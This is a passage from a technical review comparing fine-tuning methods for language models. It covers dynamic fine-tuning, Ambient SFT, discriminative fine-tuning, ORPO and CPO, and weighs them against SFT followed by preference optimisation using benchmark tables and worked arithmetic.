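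Part of dynamic fine-tuning's advantage over SFT may come from the temperature at which the models were tested. Wu and colleagues generated answers at temperature 1.0, where improbable tokens are sometimes sampled. Dynamic fine-tuning pushes many token probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the model makes fewer random errors at that temperature even if it is no better at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues, who tested at temperature 0.3 and tuned each method's learning rate, found dynamic fine-tuning worse than SFT on all three of their models, by 6.6, 1.3 and 0.4 points. They also used different training data from Wu and colleagues, so temperature may not fully explain the difference in results. Gan and colleagues found that dynamic fine-tuning scored about 3 points higher than SFT on the Qwen models and 2 points lower on the Llama model.

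Dynamic fine-tuning can fail when the model has to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.14%. The model gives low probability to the tokens of a fact it does not know, and the multiplier reduces the weight of those tokens in training.

Zhang and colleagues' in-distribution fine-tuning is meant to separate ordinary uncertainty from conflict with a confident prediction. It weights a token by $p^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma = \exp(-\log p - H)$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the model and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. If ten continuations are equally likely, each has probability 0.1 and the weight is also 0.1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the less likely one,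 the weight is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A model that is confidently wrong would learn almost nothing from the correction, so the weakness on new facts could be worse here. Adding the weighting to hinted decoding gained 1.4 points on the pretrained model and lost 0.1 on each of the others.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Ambient SFT, the method of Daras and colleagues, leaves the ordinary SFT loss in place and adds a term that keeps the model roughly in line with its pretrained version:

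$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{pre}}^{(T)} \,\|\, \pi^{(T)}\big)$$

The superscript means that both models' logits are divided by a temperature $T$ before the comparison. At $T = 1$, the term pushes the model towards close agreement with one that has not yet learned the task. Higher temperatures flatten both distributions and reduce the penalty for disagreement. Daras and colleagues prove an upper bound on the divergence that is proportional to $1/T^2$, so at their setting of $T = 2.5$ the bound is 16% of its value at $T = 1$. A quarter of the updates use this term, which makes training about 10% slower.

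They fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models on about 21,000 instruction examples:

| Model and training | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | Average change from SFT, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 33.8 | 53.5 | 37.9 | +9.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 24.3 | 61.0 | 58.8 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Ambient SFT | 40.4 | 72.3 | 52.3 | +20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 48.5 | 85.8 | 56.2 | +9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 38.7 | 80.4 | 77.1 | – |
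| Qwen3-8B, Ambient SFT | 53.5 | 87.5 | 71.7 | +10.2% |

The rows without training show that SFT lowered the 8B model's average so much that most of the 10.2% gain over SFT only recovers that loss. A contrastive method that beat SFT by 5% on this model would still leave it worse on average than before training.

In most of these runs, models trained with Ambient SFT follow instructions less well than models trained with SFT. Setting a separate temperature for each source in the training data reduced this deficit to 0.6 points on the 1.7B model and turned it into a gain of 1.5 points on the 8B model. Two other ways of staying close to the pretrained model also did well on the 1.7B model: matching the pretrained model at $T = 1$ gave a gain of 17.0% over SFT, and penalizing changes to the weights gave 15.3%. On reasoning data, Ambient SFT's gain over SFT was only 3.5%, and both alternatives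 did worse than SFT.

### Which comparisons exist

Contrastive methods have met some of these improved versions of SFT in the same experiment, but not others.

| Version of SFT | Contrastive rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic fine-tuning | DPO (Wu and colleagues) | Well ahead |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | DPO and SimPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Behind both on all three models |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | Group fine-tuning (Gan and colleagues) | Behind on all four models |
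| SFT on hinted solutions | DPO and SimPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Ahead of both on all three models |
| Ambient SFT | None; Daras and colleagues compare it with other regularisers | Unknown |

None of these experiments includes discriminative fine-tuning, SPIN or SPACE, the methods meant to improve on SFT using only demonstrations. Comparing discriminative fine-tuning directly with Ambient SFT would be especially informative, because discriminative fine-tuning pushes the new model away from the pretrained model's answers, while Ambient SFT pulls it back towards the pretrained model's predictions.

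## Whether the preference-optimisation stage can be dropped

A method can beat SFT and still fall short of SFT followed by preference optimisation, the pipeline it would have to replace. Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) shortens this pipeline by doing without preference data. ORPO keeps the preference pairs but combines the preference and SFT losses in one stage, starting from the pretrained model. DFT roughly matches the full pipeline on benchmarks but trails its best versions when a judge compares answers. ORPO looked better than the full pipeline in 2024, but two-stage training did better in a later, more careful comparison.

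### Demonstrations alone against the full pipeline

Guo and colleagues compared DFT with two versions of SFT→PO. The usual version runs SFT on UltraChat and then preference optimisation on UltraFeedback. The other uses UltraFeedback for both stages, with the preferred answers as demonstrations for SFT. They trained DFT on the same preferred answers. The last column below leaves out TruthfulQA, a test on which a model's score can rise through changes unrelated to its general ability.

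| Training | SFT data | Average of seven benchmarks | Without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 61.79 | 63.7 |
| DFT | None | 62.84 | 64.6 |
| DFT2 | None | 62.56 | 64.0 |
| SFT→KTO | UltraFeedback | 63.04 | 64.5 |
| SFT→DPO | UltraFeedback | 62.98 | 64.2 |
| SFT→SimPO | UltraFeedback | 62.06 | 62.5 |
| SFT→KTO | UltraChat | 61.01 | 61.7 |
| SFT→DPO | UltraChat | 57.67 | 58.4 |

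DFT beats the usual DPO pipeline by 5.17 points, but changing the SFT data raises that pipeline's score by 5.31, so the whole lead could come from the data. Plain SFT on UltraFeedback beats all seven UltraChat pipelines that Guo and colleagues tested. They suspect that UltraFeedback's preferred answers are better demonstrations. The training also differed, since Guo and colleagues used checkpoints released by SimPO's developers for the UltraChat models but trained the others themselves.

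When both stages use the same data, DFT scores 0.20 points below KTO and 0.14 below DPO. These gaps are too small to rank the methods from single training runs. Without TruthfulQA, DFT is slightly ahead of both, because much of the preference stage's gain over SFT comes from that test. DPO raises the TruthfulQA score by 5.6 points and lowers the IFEval score by 2.

DFT still benefits from preference data. UltraFeedback contains four answers to each prompt, written by different models and rated by GPT-4. DFT trains on the answers that GPT-4 rated above their rivals, even though it discards the rest. A stricter test would use an answer picked at random from the four, or demonstrations that nobody had ranked.

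The preference stage does better on AlpacaEval 2, where DFT is roughly level with KTO but behind DPO and SimPO. Guo and colleagues point out that all three preference methods produce longer answers than DFT, with SimPO's by far the longest, and that the GPT-4 judge tends to favour longer answers. But their win rates are already corrected for length, and DPO's answers are only 9% longer than DFT's. Length may therefore explain part of SimPO's lead, but probably not much of DPO's.

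Another possible explanation is the choice of judge. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and a version of GPT-4 judges the comparisons in AlpacaEval 2, so preference optimisation on those labels trains a model towards the judge's preferences. This serves the stage's purpose if those preferences resemble users'. The model with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, a SimPO model that began with SFT on UltraChat, averages only 57.86 on the seven benchmarks, five points below DFT. Whether the stage is worth keeping depends a good deal on whether AlpacaEval 2 or the seven benchmarks matter more.

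### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration provides one good answer but no measure of how much worse the alternatives are. DFT assumes that the answers it samples are worse than the demonstration, but it doesn't measure how much worse. With many demonstrations per prompt, a model could learn which answers people give most often, but the most common answer is not always the best.

Trade-offs are harder still to learn from demonstrations, which can show the compromise one writer chose but not the alternatives the writer rejected. Suppose a complete answer takes a page and a shorter one omits a minor exception. A person who picks the shorter answer gives some evidence of how much completeness matters to a reader in a hurry.

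Preference data convey trade-offs imperfectly too, because the people who label them disagree. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO gives each answer a single reward, so it cannot represent this cycle of majority preferences.

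Demonstrations can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to help with harmless ones that sound similar, but they cannot show whether it is worse to refuse a nurse's question about a lethal dose or to answer a poisoner's. Contrastive training that uses the model's own unchecked samples as negatives can also discourage correct refusals, because those samples will include refusals if the model already refuses dangerous requests. Labelled pairs do not always prevent this. DPO on pairs that favoured refusals more than halved one model's refusal rate when most pairs contained two refusals.

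Zeng and colleagues write that demonstrations typically cost more to collect than preferences, which makes sense if judging two answers takes less work than writing a good one. A team that drops the preference stage to save money on data may therefore be giving up the cheaper data.

### ORPO and contrastive preference optimisation

The 2024 attempts to combine the stages keep the preference pairs. ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, starts from the typical probability of a token in an answer,

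$$p(y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big),$$

and turns it into odds, $\text{odds}(y) = p(y)/(1-p(y))$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right).$$

ORPO's loss has two terms. The first is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, divided by the answer's length. The second is a pairwise logistic loss on the log-odds of the preferred and rejected answers. It needs no reference model, so ORPO runs two forward passes per pair, while DPO runs four.

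ORPO can start from a pretrained model, where DPO and SimPO do so badly, because at a setting like $\lambda = 0.1$, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, it is SFT with a small contrastive correction. For example, if the preferred answer has $p = 0.4$ and the rejected one has $p = 0.3$, the SFT term pushes up the preferred answer's average log-probability with a strength of 1. The contrastive term adds 0.065 to that and pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of 0.056, so the total upward push is 19 times the downward one.

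Hong and colleagues justify using odds partly by their effect on the gradient, which contains the factor $1/(1-p)$. This factor grows with the answer's probability $p$, from 1.1 at $p = 0.1$ to 10 at $p = 0.9$, so it amplifies the gradient for likely answers, not for unlikely ones as they write. This helps ORPO, because the factor barely increases the gradient for an improbable rejected answer.

The original results were striking. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. On the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, it won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO, 50.6% after SFT→DPO and 48.4% after SFT. In smaller experiments with OPT models, a reward model chose between ORPO's answers and those of SFT→DPO:

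| Model size | ORPO's win rate over SFT→DPO, HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO lost or tied at the two smaller sizes and won at the largest. It also beat plain SFT in every case, with win rates between 69% and 84%. However, the Phi-2 model's answers were less varied after ORPO than after SFT→DPO, with an average similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.80 among five answers to the same prompt.

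The baselines are the weak part of this evidence. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SFT, and then with DPO, neither model produced outputs that they could evaluate. They took this as a sign that ORPO learns faster from limited data. But SFT on about 60,000 good answers usually produces a 7-billion-parameter model that can hold a conversation, so a fault in the training seems at least as likely.

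Contrastive preference optimisation, or CPO, appeared in the same year for machine translation. Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025), in *InPars+*, describe its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

This objective is DPO without the reference model, plus an SFT loss. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, notes that ORPO has the same two parts but uses odds instead of probabilities and divides log-probabilities by response length.

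CPO's distinguishing feature is its data. Its developers, Xu, Sharaf and others, wanted to exceed the quality of human reference translations, which limits what SFT can reach. They collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model in training. A scoring model that needs no reference then ranked them, and the best and worst became the preference pair. A poor human translation could therefore become the negative example, which is impossible in SFT on demonstrations.

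CPO does not remove the initial SFT stage, though. According to Guo and colleagues, the translation experiments began with a model that had already been through SFT. Krastev and colleagues also began with an instruction-tuned model, which they trained on 100,000 passages to write search queries for documents. They report better retrieval with less need to filter the queries. In Guo and colleagues' benchmarks, CPO after SFT on UltraChat averaged 56.67, a point below DPO in the same pipeline.

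### One stage against two on the same data

The 2026 conference version of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tests the one-stage idea more fairly. It compares one-stage and two-stage training for ORPO and a related method, ASFT, using Llama 3.1 8B. UltraFeedback supplied both the SFT answers and the preference pairs, so the second stage added no new data. The one-stage runs lasted one or two epochs to keep the training budgets similar, and both setups included a learning-rate search.

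The study concludes that moving the SFT term into a separate stage is essential for the best results, even for losses designed to avoid one. Adding a scaling factor $\beta$ to the log-odds improved both methods further. After tuning, none of the preference losses in the study did better than DPO. Whether a loss compared the two answers or treated each separately mattered more than whether it used odds or a ratio to a reference.

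The study's theoretical motivation is weaker than its result. The study argues that ORPO's contrastive term already contains the SFT loss, which would make the separate SFT term redundant. Expanding the contrastive term produces $-\log p(y_w)$, but also another term that offsets it. If training halves the odds of both answers, the contrastive term does not change. An SFT term or an earlier SFT stage is therefore needed to keep the preferred answer probable.

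Two stages may work better partly because each can use its own learning rate. SFT ran at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and the preference stage at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, six to twelve times lower. A one-stage method has to learn the chat format and the finer distinctions between answers at the same learning rate. It also starts training against rejected answers while the model can barely write a chat answer.

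The SFT stage can be short, however. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 dialogues before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set. For a team that has preference pairs, shortening the SFT stage looks safer than merging it with preference training.

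### Which stage sets the model's stances

Average scores are a poor measure of the stances a model takes on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues measured these stances with 550 questions on 11 topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers found that SFT changed stances early and strongly, towards the stance most common in the SFT data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and models trained on WildChat became more neutral. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and models trained on it gave more supportive answers.

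They conclude that preference optimisation with standard datasets causes little or no change. This holds better for DPO than for the other two methods they tested. The table gives the largest change in the probability of any stance after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

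For comparison, SFT on Alpaca raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 0.15. A shift of 0.27 is hardly minimal, although SFT on WildChat produced a larger one of 0.38.

Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, to test whether the data or the algorithms limited the change. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53, more than SFT had changed any stance in the figures above. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it. PPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model probably limited its effect, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

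DPO moved the model only part of the way when the preferred answers opposed what it had learned in SFT. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a stronger gradient when the reference already favours the preferred answer, but DPO's weight on a pair depends only on how far the log-ratios have moved, not on which answer the reference favours. A simpler explanation is that training which multiplies the odds of a stance by ten raises its probability from 40% to 87%, but from 5% to only 34%.

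So a preference stage whose pairs differ mainly in tone and length may do little to change a model's stances, and a team could drop it without affecting them much. The choice of SFT data deserves more attention. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence of the same pattern in safety. When the pairs differ in substance, the preference stage has a large effect. However, the synthetic experiment did not include a run of SFT on the preferred answers alone, which might have moved the model as far.

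### Labels on the model's own answers

A separate preference stage has the advantage of using the model's own answers. After SFT, these answers are good enough to be worth judging, and people or a reward model can label them. A one-stage method that starts from a pretrained model has to use pairs collected from other models, whatever its loss function.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the danger of fixed preference pairs with an example that has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces C. The only preference pair favours A over B. DPO's loss is lowest when B has probability zero, whether the remaining probability all goes to A or is split between A and C. Because the pair doesn't include C, training may make C more likely. If a judge instead labelled samples drawn from the model during training, C would appear among them once it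 became likely, and the judge could mark it down.

Tajwar and others made the general case for training on a model's own answers in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). Guo and colleagues list it among several studies that favour self-generated data because the model trains on answers closer to what it writes and explores a wider range of them. In another 2024 comparison, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 judged models trained on HH-RLHF. PPO, which samples from the current model throughout training, won 42% of comparisons, DPO on fixed pairs won 30%, and 28% were ties. PPO also uses a separate reward model, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference.

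Fresh samples may add little unless a judge labels each one, because the labels supply the new information. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, DPO with unlabelled samples as negatives did only slightly better than continued SFT.

Zeng and colleagues also trained on fresh samples from the language model without preference labels. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, first trains a reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of new answers, and repeats both steps. All the models in the table started from the same Mistral-7B model, which had already been through SFT on UltraChat.

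| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round 1 | 6.33 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round 2 | 6.60 |

The first-round difference of 0.17 is small for a test with 80 questions. SPIN improved steadily in the original experiments, so its severe collapse in the second round is more likely due to the settings than the method. The rise from 5.37 to 6.60 suggests that demonstrations contain more than SFT extracts from them. But this approach only removes the need for preference labels. It still requires an SFT stage, a reward model and reinforcement learning, so the pipeline is more complex than SFT→DPO.

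Zeng and colleagues also use both kinds of data, training a single reward model on demonstrations and preference pairs together. It scored 72.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, compared with 71.2% for one trained on preferences alone. In their experiments the language model again started from an SFT checkpoint, although they present the method as merging the two stages into one.

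### What developers do in 2026

Some recent pipelines omit the preference-pair stage but do not rely on SFT alone. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes how the company trained a language model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active for each token. The developers identified where a preliminary SFT model tended to fail, especially in tasks that require a series of actions, and produced demonstrations aimed at those failures. They then ran SFT again from the pretrained model on the enlarged dataset.

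They made seven specialist teachers from that SFT model. They trained six by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using automatic verifiers in 13 domains, and gave the seventh, for software engineering, further SFT. They then used on-policy distillation to combine the teachers' skills in a single student. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes a similar recipe as common. The outline does not include preference pairs, but the verifiers and teachers serve the same purpose by giving the model feedback on its own attempts.

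Small specialist models are sometimes still trained with SFT followed by preference optimisation. In *RiverONE*, Ma, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 1.9 billion parameters to read quantum computer calibration plots. They used two phases of SFT, then a preference stage that sums three losses: DPO, a loss for classifying each answer as good or bad, and an SFT anchor. Another model generated 4,326 of the calibration examples for the preference stage. The paper compares the SFT phases in detail, and the two combined average 72.5 on the calibration benchmark, but no result isolates the effect of the preference stage.

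Two reports are too few to show what most developers do, but they show that both choices are in use and that a pipeline without preference pairs can still have more than one stage. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, shows that verifiers do not cover everything. According to Zeng and colleagues, a version trained only on rule-based rewards had poor language skills and mixed languages in its answers. The developers used SFT and preference-based learning in later stages to fix this.

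### The comparison that would settle it

An experiment to settle whether the preference stage can be dropped would compare four training procedures, using the same pretrained model and prompts: SFT alone, a contrastive method alone, SFT followed by preference optimisation (PO), and the contrastive method followed by PO. If PO adds as much after contrastive training as it does after SFT, contrastive training and PO provide different improvements, and the contrastive method can at best replace SFT. If PO adds almost nothing after contrastive training, the contrastive method has already provided the improvement that PO would have.

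Guo and colleagues ran three of the four arms, omitting preference optimisation after DFT. There appears to be no published experiment with all four on the same data, but the original SPIN experiment comes closest. In that experiment, DPO added 3.17 points to the benchmark average after SFT and 0.89 after SPIN, so SPIN seems to have supplied most, but not all, of DPO's gain. However, SPIN trained on UltraChat demonstrations and DPO on separate labelled pairs, and SPIN came after an SFT stage. More than one later SFT run on UltraChat has shown that plain SFT could have gained much more from that data, which would reduce the 3.17-point gain from DPO.

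A proper test would need repeated runs, because the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences and so includes noise from all four arms. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, five runs of each arm give a standard error of 0.63, so an effect of one point would still be uncertain. The judge that compares answers should also not have labelled the training data, and the test should include demonstrations that nobody selected by preference.

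### When to keep the stage and when to drop it

Dropping the preference-optimisation stage is reasonable when the only available pairs are old answers from other models that differ mainly in style. Good demonstrations then teach most of what the pairs could, and a contrastive method may add a little. If a reliable checker exists, it is also reasonable to replace the stage with training on the checker's feedback on the model's own attempts, because that feedback is more exact than a preference label.

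The preference-optimisation stage is worth keeping when people or a trustworthy reward model can judge the model's current answers, and when success depends on tone, the balance between completeness and brevity, or when to refuse. It is also worth keeping when the demonstrations are mediocre, since pairs with a clear difference in quality can train a model to give better answers than those in the pairs. In these cases, a short SFT stage followed by preference training is a better default than a one-stage loss.

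A team can test whether its own model needs a preference stage before paying for a full set of labels. It can train the model with the contrastive method, collect a few thousand preference labels on that model's answers, run a short preference stage and compare the two models on new prompts. With 400 blind comparisons the standard error is 2.5 points, so a win rate of 55% or more for the preference-trained model would be fair evidence that the stage still helps. A result near 50% is a reason to drop the stage, provided that the team separately checks refusals and other rare but serious cases.
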